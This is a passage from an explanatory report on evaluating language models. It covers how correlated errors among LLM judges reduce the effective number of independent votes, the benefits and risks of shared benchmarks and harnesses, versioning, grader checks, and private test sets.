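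Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The effective number of votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

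Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two graders with that correlation each miss a flaw 10% of the time, both miss it 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%, of the time. Adding the second grader therefore reduces misses from 10% to 6%, while an independent one would reduce them to 1%.

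Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent votes but not always better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones. This mixed panel had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models from different companies. On the same test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the three leading models 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three leading models 68.0%.

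Evaluators may be able to choose judges by how differently they behave instead of by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models with a compression program, which can store two texts in less space if they share patterns. After correcting for how tempting each question's wrong answers were, they found that pairs of models with the least similar patterns still failed together more often than chance, but the excess was only about half that of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers did little to predict shared failures. The link is modest and concerns benchmark questions, so an evaluator would still need to check the chosen judges on its own task.

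### The case for sharing

If every organisation wrote its own harness, their scores would be hard to compare. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* explains that small details of a harness often affect a model's score, and that papers frequently leave them out. A common harness tests every model with the same inputs and the same code.

Shared tools also have more users to find faults. The reports about Terminal-Bench came from many people, and Buchanan and colleagues incorporated 11 defective tasks that the AI company Z.ai had already identified. If each company had kept a private version of the test, each would have had to find those faults itself. One repair to a shared test can correct everyone's results, as it did for all the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Smaller organisations benefit most, since few could build a tool like Inspect.

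These are strong reasons to share tools for ranking models. They are weaker for deciding whether an update is safe to release, because evaluators then need someone to notice what the others missed. Evaluators can use common tests to compare models, but at least one evaluator should use substantially different tools or tests.

### Making shared tests safer

Evaluators should record the versions of the test, harness, environment and grading model with every result. These records won't prevent a bad release, but when someone finds a fault, evaluators can look up which results depended on the faulty version. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases of each benchmark, with a hash for every task and a public list of changes. If the grading model is hosted, its provider may still change parts of the system that the evaluator can't record.

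After a repair, evaluators can run older models on the repaired version or newer models on the faulty one. Both give a fair comparison, but only results from the repaired version should support a decision about safety. Developers also need to retest updates they have already released, since the fault may have hidden a flaw in them. Retesting can be expensive, and outsiders can't do it once a provider retires a hosted model.

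A second implementation of the harness can expose faults that users of a single one would miss. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a similar case, in which Hugging Face investigated why its leaderboard's scores for Meta's LLaMA models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, differed from published ones. In the earlier example, moving one of the three evaluators to a separate harness cuts the chance that all of them miss the flaw from 2.1% to 0.3%. That assumes the two harnesses fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt. A second harness that runs the same questions would also reproduce any faults in them.

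Checking the grader on known answers is cheaper. Buchanan and colleagues find tasks that have broken since release by running each task's reference solution, which should pass. Evaluators should also submit solutions with deliberate mistakes, as *Veritas* did, because a grader that accepts everything would pass the first check. Neither check needs a new model or a large budget, so evaluators could run both after every update to the harness.

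AI agents can also look for defects, but people still need to review their findings. In the Terminal-Bench audit, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI largely agreed on which tasks were defective and why. But the maintainers ultimately repaired only 57% of the tasks the audit process flagged, and the process missed 29% of the tasks they repaired. Because models share errors, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a test is sound.

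Private test sets protect against leaked answers. Scale AI, which released SWE-bench Pro, also tests models on private commercial code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Leaks may explain some of the difference, but the private tasks may be harder. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from reporting faults in them, so the owner should let at least one independent group inspect them.

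The questions the retailer draws from its own customers already serve as a private test set. A defective public benchmark can't affect the results on those questions, but a faulty harness or grader can. If the retailer uses a model to grade the answers, an employee could also grade a random sample from both the old and the new assistant. Comparing the two sets of grades would show whether the model is biased towards one of the assistants.
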